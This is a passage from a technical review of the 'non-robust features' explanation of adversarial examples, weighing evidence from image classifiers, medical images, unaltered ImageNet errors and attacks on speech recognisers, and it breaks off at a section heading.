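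So non-robust features explain most of what PGD does to this network at budgets of about 3/255 and above, including the standard 8/255, and bugs matter most at smaller budgets. However, these figures describe only the perturbations that PGD finds. Any change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the bugs still exist at the larger budget even though PGD no longer uses them. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at 8/255 with examples that hardly ever transferred. At that budget, an attacker can fool a standard network on almost any image using either non-robust features or bugs, so a defence against only one of them will not make the network robust.

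Adversarial training gives some protection against both bugs and features. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Crawford and colleagues lost 26 points, while the standard network lost 93. By the same calculation, bugs caused about 10 of the 26 points and features about 17.

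## Tests with other learners, other data and unaltered images

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from networks trained to label photographs of everyday objects. If non-robust features are a property of the data, other learning methods should be able to use them, and other kinds of images should contain them. The features may be of little use elsewhere if they come mainly from one way of training.

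### Learners that never see labels

Li and colleagues tested this with three forms of self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels on a task built from the images themselves. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image and different activations to copies of different images. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. To turn each network into a classifier, they froze it and trained a single linear layer on its activations, using labels. They compared these classifiers with an ordinary supervised network.

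They made a robust version of CIFAR-10 by using the rebuilding procedure of Ilyas and colleagues with an adversarially trained classifier. They made a non-robust version by using the same procedure with a standard classifier and keeping each change within an L2 budget of 0.5. They then trained all four learners on each version and divided each learner's test accuracy by the accuracy it reached after training on the original images. By their definition, a feature is truly useful only if this ratio stays high even for the worst of the four learners.

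On CIFAR-10, the worst learner kept 79% of its usual accuracy with the robust version and 31% with the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, the supervised network kept 65% of its usual accuracy with non-robust features, but the diffusion network kept only 14%. With robust features, both kept more than 85%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" that help with one way of training but not others. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

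The comparison with a backdoor is wrong in an important respect, because networks trained on relabelled adversarial datasets classify ordinary photographs well above chance. A network that had learned only a planted mark would fail on those photographs, which don't contain it. The ratios also make the features look less useful than they are. The contrastive learner's ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.43. A contrastive classifier in a related test was right on about 79% of unaltered images. If that figure applies here, the learner's accuracy with non-robust features would be roughly 34%, against 10% for guessing.

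The best reply to Li and colleagues is that training without labels does not favor features that correlate with the label, which is how Ilyas and colleagues defined useful features. In the two-feature example, a learner that keeps only the direction in which the inputs vary most would discard x₂, the better predictor, because the large noisy cue, x₁, accounts for more than 99% of the variance. Something similar probably happens with the non-robust dataset. The visible content of each picture is unrelated to its label, and the only pattern that predicts the label is too faint to matter much for filling in patches or removing noise. The low ratios therefore reflect which patterns these learners encode more than whether the patterns predict the label.

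Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that is harder to answer. They used the self-supervised networks to make perturbations, starting from random noise, and trained all four learners on the results. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network that supplied the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
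| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Here the supervised network had labels, and no visible object competed with the perturbation. It still reached only 18.7%, while the contrastive learner reached 60% with the same features. The contrastive learner made 2,000 passes through the data and the supervised network made 50, but the gap is large. It is evidence against the idea that a dataset contains one set of non-robust features that any learner will find. The weaker account that Engstrom and colleagues had already given still fits the result. In that account, the data contain many predictive patterns, and the learner affects which ones a network uses.

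The limited transfer between these learners fits that weaker form, though it is partly due to how Li and colleagues built the attack. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, an attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a direct attack on the labels lowered it to 0.8%. They then simplified the contrastive objective until the attack only pushed an image's activations away from their original values. This lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and they accept that the distinction between paradigms is not absolute.

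Li and colleagues also challenge the account's claims about robust features. They trained the four learners on robustified CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The supervised network kept 3.5% accuracy, the masked one 2.7% and the contrastive one 0.2%. In a separate test with an L2 budget of 0.5, supervised networks kept 8.2% accuracy without augmentation and 20.8% with flips, crops and colour changes. Li and colleagues infer that real datasets may contain no robust features that work across learners, or at least none that anyone can extract. This inference goes further than the results allow, because robustified images probably still contain non-robust patterns, which could make a network fragile even if robust patterns are present.

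### Small parts of larger patterns

If robust and non-robust features respond to overlapping parts of an image, no one could cleanly separate them in a dataset. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that they do overlap. A robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, for example, and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose. The texture predicts "dog" well, but a small change can erase it or imitate it. The paper calls such features entangled, and contrasts them with features that respond to accidents of the dataset unrelated to any visible object. (Entanglement concerns patterns in the image, whereas superposition concerns how a network stores its features.)

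The test combined the two kinds of altered data from the retraining experiments. The classifiers trained on adversarial examples relabelled at random or by a fixed rule, so that they would rely on non-robust features. The test images were rebuilt using adversarially trained networks, so that only robust features should predict the label. A classifier should do better than chance on these images if its features respond to parts of robust patterns, but not if it learned accidental patterns unrelated to the robust ones.

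The budgets in the table are for training the network used to rebuild the images. ImageNet-9 is a low-resolution version of the nine-class dataset that Ilyas and colleagues used.

| Training data | Original test images | Rebuilt, ε = 0.25 | Rebuilt, ε = 0.5 | Rebuilt, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.1% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 46.8% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
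| CIFAR-10, fixed rule | 21.9% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random labels | 49.2% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed rule | 38.3% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The random-label classifiers did at least about twice as well as guessing, but robust cues that leaked into their training data could explain some of that. The fixed rule avoids this problem. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-rule classifier scored only three or four percentage points above the 10% expected from guessing. The paper treats this as a lower bound because the misleading robust cues reduce accuracy. The ImageNet-9 results look stronger, but they are harder to judge because dogs make up a large share of that dataset.

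A more basic doubt is that the rebuilt test images may still contain non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found signs that they do, which would let a classifier that relies on those features beat chance. Entanglement could explain why the features remain, since an image can't show a dog's face without showing its nose. They could also be a by-product of the gradient descent used to rebuild the images. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it supports entanglement but doesn't establish it.

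The same paper also tested a standard CIFAR-10 network on images rebuilt from the features of other networks. It classified 58.3% of them correctly when the other network was also standard, and 83.7% when the other network had been trained against adversarial perturbations with a tiny L2 budget of 1/32. The paper concludes that separately trained networks share slightly robust features more than fragile ones. Some of the difference probably arises because images rebuilt from a standard network still look like their random starting pictures, so their visible content matches the wrong class, while the features of a more robust network visibly change the picture.

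### Drones and medical images

In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that have to recognise a single class, in this case drones, and reject everything else, including kinds of object that never appeared in training. They froze three small networks already trained on ImageNet and trained a new output module on each with 328 pictures of drones and 328 of birds and airliners. They then attacked and relabelled every picture as in D_rand, and trained a new output module on the results.

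Lau and colleagues scored the new modules by average precision, which is 1 when every drone ranks above everything else. They tested on held-out pictures, attacked and relabelled in the same way, where random ranking would score 0.5. With an L∞ budget of 0.25, the modules on MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 scored above 0.99, but the one on EfficientNetB0 scored 0.50. They conclude that non-robust features are sometimes useless for the task, and that neither a network's size nor its robustness predicts when.

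The evidence for this is weak. A budget of 0.25 lets the attacker change each colour value by about 64 of its 255 steps. That is sixteen times the 4/255 budget that the study also tried, at which the EfficientNetB0 module did learn something. The test on attacked pictures also measures only whether a module can recognise the effects of the attack, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the new network could classify unaltered images. On that test, with a budget of 0.5, all three modules scored between 0.034 and 0.039, where random ranking gives 0.035, so the two networks with supposedly useful features did no better than the third. Three networks are also too few to rule out an effect of size. The study gives reason to expect exceptions, but the account allows for them because Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that every fragile feature is useful.

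Medical images gave a more positive result. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used five collections of small images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). From each collection they built a dataset like D_rand, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, then trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered images.

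Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, because some classes are much more common than others. The new network reached 59.2% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on the chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. It clearly beat chance on all five collections. However, the experiments used only random labels, so leaked robust cues may account for part of these figures.

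To see what happens when a network does without non-robust features, they trained networks adversarially with the same budget. On unaltered images this cost between 2 and 12 points of accuracy. They then tested both kinds of network on images with artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur, changed contrast and compression. They reported these results for two of the collections:

| Collection and training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images |
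|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST, standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training helped on corrupted images in every collection except the chest X-rays. Mouton and colleagues therefore advise choosing between robust and fragile features according to the setting. A hospital whose scanners or procedures may change has more to gain from robust features, while one that needs the highest accuracy on familiar images may prefer to keep the fragile features. However, they tested only artificial corruptions and did not check whether ordinary augmentation during training would have narrowed the gap.

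### Adversarial examples as one kind of distribution shift

The results on corrupted images fit a broader view that Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks put forward in the 2019 discussion of the non-robust features account. They argued that the account is a special case of a principle familiar from research on distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. The principle is that models learn superficial correlations and fail when those correlations change. Fog or a new camera changes them by accident, while an attacker searches for the most damaging change within a set size limit.

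They pointed to an experiment with a high-pass filter, which keeps only the finest detail in an image. The filtered images look plain grey to a person, but networks trained and tested on them still classified 50% correctly among ImageNet's thousand classes. The experiment showed that fine detail correlates with class in natural images, without using an adversarial attack.

Gilmer and Hendrycks also doubted that adversarial training makes a model generally robust. It helps networks handle changes to fine and medium detail but makes them worse at handling broad, smooth ones. In one case it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. They concluded that adversarially trained networks rely on different superficial patterns, and that researchers should test against many more kinds of change. Mouton and colleagues averaged their results over corruptions, which could hide such losses behind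 an overall gain.

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-pass result as further evidence that models will use predictive patterns that make no sense to people. They agreed that small changes under a norm are a tiny part of the changes a model should withstand. But they denied that the point was already accepted, because most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have.

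The broader principle that models use superficial correlations seems right, and it explains why "non-robust" has to be defined relative to a set of changes. But it is less specific than the non-robust features account. It doesn't imply that PGD adds evidence for the target class to an image, or that a network could learn the true classes from data labelled by a fixed wrong rule. It also doesn't cover every adversarial example, since Nakkiran's non-transferring examples exploit quirks of one network that don't correspond to any correlation in the data.

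### Errors on unaltered images

If networks rely on non-robust features, those features should sometimes cause errors even on images that no attacker has altered. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They compared a standard network with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture and picked out the images that only the adversarially trained one classified correctly. They call these images "jammed" and argue that the non-robust features in them outweigh the visible evidence.

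ResNet-50 and a network trained with an L2 budget of 1 gave 2,140 jammed images, or 4.28%. Only the standard network was right on 5,002 images. The jammed share ranged from 4.3% to 5.0% across three architectures and two mild forms of adversarial training, and from 3.1% to 5.3% in a wider comparison with 17 adversarially trained networks.

Zhang and colleagues then removed fine detail from the images with a low-pass filter, the opposite of the filter described above. They converted each image into its component frequencies, deleted those above a cut-off, and converted the rest back into an image. The standard ResNet-50 had by definition misclassified every jammed image, but it classified 31.8% of them correctly after filtering. On images that both networks had classified correctly, filtering reduced its accuracy from 100% to 85.1%. On images that only the standard ResNet-50 had classified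 correctly, a stronger filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%.

The filtering result suggests that fine detail was misleading the network, so they ran a grafting test, which combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse structure of an image that both networks classified correctly. If the detail carried a misleading cue of its own, the hybrid should often have received the jammed image's wrong label. This happened in only 0.17% of random pairs, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among a thousand classes. To check the procedure, they also took jammed images apart and reassembled them, and 99.9% kept their wrong label. They conclude that fine detail misleads a network only when it lines up with the structure of its own image, which they call spectral-spatial locking.

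The cropping test supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trimmed 2% from the edges of each image, enlarged the rest to the original size, and sorted the images again. Of the 2,140 jammed images, 738 (about a third) left the group and 873 others entered it, so its size changed little. Larger crops, of up to 8%, changed more of its members. The researchers describe this as a paradox in which breaking one misleading cue lets another appear elsewhere.

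All of these results could also occur if the images are close to a network's decision boundary, where any small change will push some of them across. The standard network starts with no correct answers on the jammed group, so its accuracy there can only rise. Other borderline images will cross in the opposite direction, which keeps total accuracy roughly stable. This could also explain why grafting failed, because a borderline image need not contain a separate misleading cue to transplant. ResNet-50's confidence in these errors averaged only 0.52, compared with 0.66 on the images that it alone got right, although Zhang and colleagues say the network is often highly confident in the errors.

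The natural check is to compare two standard networks that differ only in their random starting weights, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. Earlier work gives some figures. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that for two ResNet-152s with the same accuracy, one was right and the other wrong on 10.4% of ImageNet validation images, or about 5.2% each way. When they trained ResNet-18 twice, the first network was right and the second wrong on 6.4% of all the images. The jammed share for ResNet-18 was smaller, at 4.9% to 5.0% of all the images.

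The comparison is slightly unfair to Zhang and colleagues, because their adversarially trained ResNet-18s classified only 62.3% and 63.5% of images correctly, against 69.8% for the standard one. A less accurate network should correct fewer of another's errors than an equally accurate copy would, so adversarial training may have added a little. But on about 3% of all the images, even AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, was right where Yan and colleagues' ResNet-152 was wrong. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk also found in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) that networks make increasingly different errors as their training methods diverge, and adversarial training is a considerable change of method.

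So the size of the jammed group is not evidence that non-robust features caused those errors. Such features may have caused some of the errors, which would be consistent with the account, because a useful feature only has to predict the label on average. In the two-feature example, the standard classifier is wrong on 1.3% of unaltered inputs. The most robust linear classifier gets about four in ten of those right, mostly cases in which x₂ happened to fall on the wrong side. But x₂ still predicts the label on average, and dropping it would cause far more errors than it would remove.

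To find out whether fragile cues play a special part in photographs, Zhang and colleagues would need to repeat the filtering and cropping tests on images that one standard network gets wrong and a retrained copy gets right. If filtering also corrected about 32% of these images, jamming would be ordinary disagreement between networks. A clearly lower figure would support their explanation.

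## Attacks on speech recognisers, and whether the account fits them

Speech recognition is a test of the non-robust features account on data very unlike photographs. Attackers with full access to the model can fool speech recognisers as reliably as image classifiers, but their examples have often failed to fool a second recogniser. These failures seem to be evidence against the account, which holds that separately trained networks share fragile features. However, making two recognisers output the same wrong sentence is much harder than making two image classifiers output the same wrong label, such as "frog".

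### From sound wave to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of sound. Many recognisers cut it into short overlapping frames and measure the energy at each frequency in each frame. These measurements form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, point out that these axes differ fundamentally from the horizontal and vertical axes of a photograph. Some recognisers reduce each frame further to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a short list of numbers that describes the broad shape of its spectrum. Others, such as wav2vec 2.0, take the raw waveform and learn their own filters.

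An encoder, now usually a transformer, converts the frames into a sequence of activation vectors. The recogniser then has to turn perhaps several hundred vectors into a few dozen letters without being given the timing of each letter.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this by scoring every character, plus a special blank symbol, at each frame. To read out the text, the system merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With "-" for the blank, "hh-e-ll-lo" becomes "hello". Without the blank between the two groups of l's, they would merge into one and the result would be "helo".

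Many alignments produce the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. Suppose a recording has three frames with these scores:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Five alignments spell "at": "aat" (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126), "att" (0.168), "at-" (0.048), "a-t" (0.126) and "-at" (0.063). Their probabilities sum to 0.531, so the training loss is −ln 0.531, or 0.63. The same calculation for "ta" gives a probability of 0.028 and a loss of 3.58. An attacker who wants the system to write "ta" changes the audio to lower this loss, and can do so by making any of the five alignments that spell "ta" more probable.

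An attention decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token it gives every encoder vector a weight, averages the vectors accordingly, and combines the result with what it has already written. The probability of a transcript y₁, …, yₙ for audio x is therefore

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x).

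Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, predicts each token using the ones before it, choosing from more than 50,000 tokens at every step. One wrong token therefore changes the context for all the later ones. This doesn't happen with CTC, which scores each frame without using its earlier outputs.

### What a small change means to a listener

The attacks work on the same principle as PGD on images, with a loss that covers the full transcript. *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) gives an example in which the speaker says "but you know more about that than i do sir" and the system transcribes this as "yes my dear watson i have solved the mystery". When the attacker had full access to the model, the attack produced the exact target sentence for 74% to 100% of recordings, depending on the recogniser and how it was trained.

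Researchers usually limit these perturbations by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels:

SNR(δ, x) = 10 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂² ).

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 30 dB, the perturbation has a thousandth of the recording's energy, and its L2 length is about 3% of the recording's. At 20 dB, its length is 10% of the recording's. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 114 difficult listening conditions, uses attacks with SNRs from 10 to 40 dB.

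An SNR limit is in effect an L2 budget that grows with the loudness of the recording, so the definition of a non-robust feature carries over to speech fairly easily. A feature is non-robust if it predicts that the speaker is making a certain sound at a certain moment, but a change within the limit can reverse that prediction.

Human hearing makes it harder to choose a limit on the size of a perturbation. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, note that the usual norms correlate poorly with what people hear, because a loud sound can mask a large change while a small unmasked change remains audible. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) over a whole recording is also a poor guide, since it lets an attacker put noise into a silent pause. Pizzi and colleagues therefore also average SNR over short frames, and other researchers use models of masking. Whether a cue counts as robust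 could depend on which of these limits is used.

### Why sentence-long attacks rarely transferred

*SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, found that most studies had not tested transfer, and that attacks mostly failed to transfer in those that had. According to later papers, its own experiments gave a transfer rate of about 0%, even between recognisers with the same architecture, settings and training data.

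Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause of limited transfer by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. They began with DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that researchers often attacked in those years, but its transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed. So they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for only the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies and made adversarial examples for each. An example counted as transferring if a second copy also output the attacker's chosen digit. They then repeated the test for each altered design.

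| Design | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Original small recogniser | 42% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of a character for each frame | 99% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| Learned filters instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits instead of one | 4% |

Transfer fell to 19% when the original design was trained on images of handwritten digits, each flattened into one long row of pixels, so sound itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle to transfer.

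The four-digit result is close to what we would expect if each digit transferred independently. At 42% per digit, all four would transfer 0.42⁴, or about 3%, of the time. At the same rate per word, a fifteen-word sentence would transfer roughly twice in a million attempts. Even if each word transferred 90% of the time, only about one in five such sentences would. Recognisers could therefore share many features even if whole sentences almost never transfer between them.

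Abdullah and colleagues add that targeted attacks do transfer between speaker recognition systems. These systems process audio in much the same way as speech recognisers, but they output one identity instead of a sentence.

The exactness of the target can't fully explain the table, though, because removing the recurrent layer doubled the transfer rate while the nine targets stayed the same. The architecture evidently affects either which features the copies share or how the features combine. The attack also penalised large perturbations without setting a fixed limit, so some of the examples that transferred may have changed the sound more than a small limit would allow.

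*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) instead attributes the earlier failures to perturbations that were fitted too closely to DeepSpeech. In the terms used for images, these would be adversarial bugs. As support, it cites CommanderSong, an attack hidden in music that transferred from one recogniser to another after its makers optimised it to survive random noise. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an attack embedded in a song need not be a small change.

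### More transfer between self-supervised recognisers

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found that sentence-long attacks partly transfer between recognisers in one group. These models first train on unlabelled speech with a self-supervised task, such as predicting a masked stretch of audio from its surroundings, and then learn to transcribe.

They attacked 85 short recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB. The target for each was another LibriSpeech sentence of similar length. They optimised each perturbation on two self-supervised models together, used a third to choose the best version, and tested the results on twelve other recognisers.

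Their targeted success rate is 1 minus the WER measured against the attacker's sentence, or zero if the result is negative. An attack that produces only some of the attacker's words can therefore get partial credit, unlike under the all-or-nothing rate of Abdullah and colleagues. The last column of the table is the WER against the correct transcript, capped at 100%.

| Recogniser | Unlabelled speech in pretraining | Targeted success | Error on correct text |
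|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-XLarge | Libri-Light | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec-Large | LibriSpeech | 66.0% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | LibriSpeech | 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM-Base | Libri-Light and two others | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |

To check that pretraining was responsible, the researchers compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without it. The most useful comparison was between two networks with almost the same accuracy on unaltered speech. One had pretraining and ten hours of transcribed speech (11.1% word error rate), and the other had no pretraining and 960 hours (11.3%). An attack made on a larger pretrained model scored 43.1% against the first and 11.2% against the second, measured by how closely the output's characters matched the target sentence. Two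 unrelated sentences would score about 15% to 20%. This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but the attack, made on a single model, was weak and scored zero against both networks when measured by whole words.

Olivier and colleagues use the account of Ilyas and colleagues to explain their results. They argue that speech is redundant, since a listener can follow it with most frequencies removed. A network that learns only to transcribe can therefore rely on a subset of the available cues, and two such networks may learn different subsets. Self-supervised networks have to predict the audio itself, so they learn far more of the cues, and any two of them have more in common. This reasoning fits the image networks that Yang and colleagues trained to have different weaknesses, which kept most of their accuracy but shared hardly any adversarial examples.

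This hypothesis is plausible, but Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap in features and say it would be difficult to measure. More overlap would raise transfer whether the shared features were patterns in speech or quirks that a common architecture and pretraining task always produce. Shared data also does not guarantee transfer. WavLM was pretrained partly on Libri-Light, like the two attacked models, yet its targeted rate was only 21.7%. Its pretraining also involved removing noise, which may have made it rely less on faint cues.

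These results differ from Li and colleagues' findings in images, where attacks hardly transferred between learning objectives. Wav2vec 2.0 is pretrained with a contrastive objective and HuBERT by predicting clusters of sounds. Yet an attack on HuBERT alone scored 71.8% on characters against a wav2vec 2.0 model with the same pretraining data. One likely reason is that both models were later trained with CTC to transcribe the same recordings, whereas Li and colleagues attacked the self-supervised objectives themselves.

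### Testing the exactness of the target

If precision is what stops transfer, an easier target should transfer between ordinary recognisers. Olivier and colleagues trained five small recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, identical except for their random seeds, and designed attacks that tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript. The attacks worked on the model they were made for at least 96% of the time. They transferred 18% of the time on average across the twenty pairs of models, compared with 0% for full sentences in the earlier experiments. Those experiments used a different architecture, so the two sets of results differ in more than target length.

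They also tried a harder image attack, which aimed to control a network's top k predictions for a CIFAR-10 picture, in order (for example "car", then "bird", then "frog"), instead of producing a single wrong class. With k = 1, more than 30% of attacks transferred to another network. As k grew, the transfer score fell to nearly 10%, the level of random guessing, while the score on the attacked network stayed above 95%. The score averages over the k positions, so the drop is not just due to the multiplication of probabilities that makes long sentences hard. It may partly reflect the tiny differences in probability that determine a network's lower-ranked predictions. Still, it shows that very exact attacks can fail to transfer even in images, where there is independent evidence that networks share features.

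### Whisper and other recent recognisers

The success rates from 2022 are now mostly of historical interest, and neither study tested Whisper. Newer work has concentrated on untargeted attacks, which only have to introduce errors into the transcript, so the need to reproduce an exact sentence no longer hinders transfer.

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) report the highest transfer. They fine-tuned public versions of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS (a multilingual recogniser) on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then attacked the public originals, with an SNR of at least 27 dB, and tested the resulting audio on the fine-tuned copies. The copies' average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. This is a serious security problem for organisations that keep a fine-tuned model private, but it provides little evidence about features in the data, because each copy started from the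 weights of the model under attack and could inherit its bugs as well as its features.

Transfer between unrelated recognisers is much weaker. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made untargeted attacks on Whisper-small and tested them on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 recognisers that use CTC. Most attacks that directly altered the waveform transferred poorly, often leaving the error rate close to its normal level.

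Liao and colleagues got better transfer by changing speech features instead of the waveform. They passed each recording through WavLM, altered its activations by up to 10% of their norm, and used a second network to turn the result back into sound. Word error rates reached 39.8% on HuBERT, 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0 and 53.0% on Whisper-large. This fits the idea that examples transfer when they alter features that many recognisers use. But the limit applied to WavLM's activations, not to the sound, so the altered features may well be robust ones that a small change to the waveform could not reverse.

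None of these experiments attacked an audio language model, in which a speech encoder passes its output to a much larger general model trained on text. This design could affect how attacks transfer.

### Whether weak transfer counts against the account

Sentence-long attacks fail to transfer, but this is weak evidence against non-robust features, because small errors multiply over a sentence, easier targets transfer better, and attacks with exact targets also fail to transfer between image models. A bigger problem for the account is that untargeted attacks transfer weakly from Whisper to the CTC recognisers. This implies either that these systems share few of the fragile cues that waveform attacks exploit, or that the attacks mostly exploit bugs.

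The account can accommodate this, since Engstrom and colleagues accept that architecture and training affect which features a network learns. But if low transfer is taken to mean that two models use different features, and high transfer that they share them, no transfer rate could count against the account. Researchers could test it by first measuring the overlap, for instance by checking whether two recognisers respond to the same faint cues in unaltered speech, and then predicting which pairs will share adversarial examples. Olivier and colleagues come closest to this by comparing models with and without pretraining, but they infer the overlap instead of measuring it.

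Speech recognisers trained for robustness do show the expected loss of accuracy on unaltered speech. When Nafez and colleagues included adversarial examples in fine-tuning, the average WER under transferred attacks fell from 92.6% to 42.8%, but the average WER on unaltered speech rose from 16.4% to 20.3%, with a rise in all twelve combinations of language and model. As with images, this could be because the models stopped using useful but fragile cues, or because they lacked the capacity or training time for a harder task.

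### What a direct test on audio would need

Transfer and lost accuracy are indirect evidence. None of these speech studies ran the more direct test of retraining a recogniser on relabelled adversarial audio.

Single words would be the easiest place to start, and the Speech Commands collection that Abdullah and colleagues used has 30 of them. A researcher could build a spoken version of D_det from its clips, train a new network on it from random weights, and test the network on unaltered clips. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time if the words were equally common, so accuracy well above that would mean that the perturbations contained cues to real speech.

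With sentences, the fixed rule could always replace a given word with the same other word, so that "door" always becomes "river". The new recogniser would have to match faint cues to the right moments while the audible words matched a different transcript. It would also learn ordinary word order from the labels, which could help it write plausible text without using the perturbations. A control network would therefore need to be trained on the same labels and the unperturbed recordings. The researcher would score both networks against the true and substituted transcripts, since WER has no standard chance level for comparison.

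The new recogniser would have to be trained without a pretrained encoder, because its success might otherwise come from what the encoder had already learned about speech. It would help to repeat the experiment with perturbations from an adversarially trained recogniser and with examples designed not to transfer, the two controls that were informative for images. All this would take a lot of computing, since the 100-hour portion of LibriSpeech has about 28,500 recordings and Pizzi and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 steps for each attack.

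The claim that adversarial perturbations contain patterns useful on unaltered data therefore rests on image experiments alone. So does the less certain claim that ordinary training on data stripped of such patterns gives a more robust network. The estimates of how many attacks exploit features and how many exploit bugs also come only from image classifiers, with limits on perturbation size that have no direct equivalent in decibels. Any argument for training speech recognisers toward robust features has to depend on these three results from vision.

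## Multi-task training of a speech recogniser toward robust features

Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, cite Ilyas and colleagues for the claim that adversarial examples come from non-robust features. They try to make a speech recogniser learn robust features instead by training it on several tasks at once. Their best recogniser output fewer of the attacker's words than one trained only to transcribe. The evidence that robust features caused this improvement is much weaker than the evidence for the improvement itself.

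### Why several tasks might favour robust features

In multi-task learning, a shared encoder turns the input into activations, and several output modules, called heads, each use those activations for a different task. Training adjusts the encoder to lower a weighted sum of the heads' losses, so cues that help with several tasks can lower the sum more than a fragile cue that helps with only one. Das and Chau therefore expected the encoder to learn features that are harder to attack.

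The researchers also wanted a defence that needs little computation. Adversarial training is slow because the trainer has to attack every batch, and defences that clean up the audio add computation each time someone uses the recogniser. An extra head adds relatively little computation to training, and the user can discard it afterwards.

The account of Ilyas and colleagues doesn't imply that multi-task training will make a recogniser more robust, but a second task can help in the two-feature example. Suppose the encoder passes on a single number, a weighted sum of the large noisy cue x₁ and the faint consistent cue x₂, which one head uses to predict the label and another uses to estimate x₁. If the two tasks count equally and their targets have the same variance, least squares gives x₂ about 7 times the weight of x₁, compared with 40 times when the label is the only target. Accuracy on unaltered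 inputs falls from 98.7% to 94.5%, but accuracy under an L2 attack with ε = 0.2 rises from 9% to 61%.

This benefit disappears if the encoder can pass on two numbers, because each head then gets the best mixture for its own task and the label head's ratio returns to 40. If the second head has to estimate x₂ instead of x₁, the single-number encoder becomes more fragile, with a ratio of about 99. So in this example a second task helps only if it favours robust cues and the encoder can't pass on enough numbers to serve each task separately. A large speech encoder may not have that limit, although gradient descent could still favour shared cues for other reasons. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether multi-task learning makes a real network more robust.

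### Results and warnings from image models

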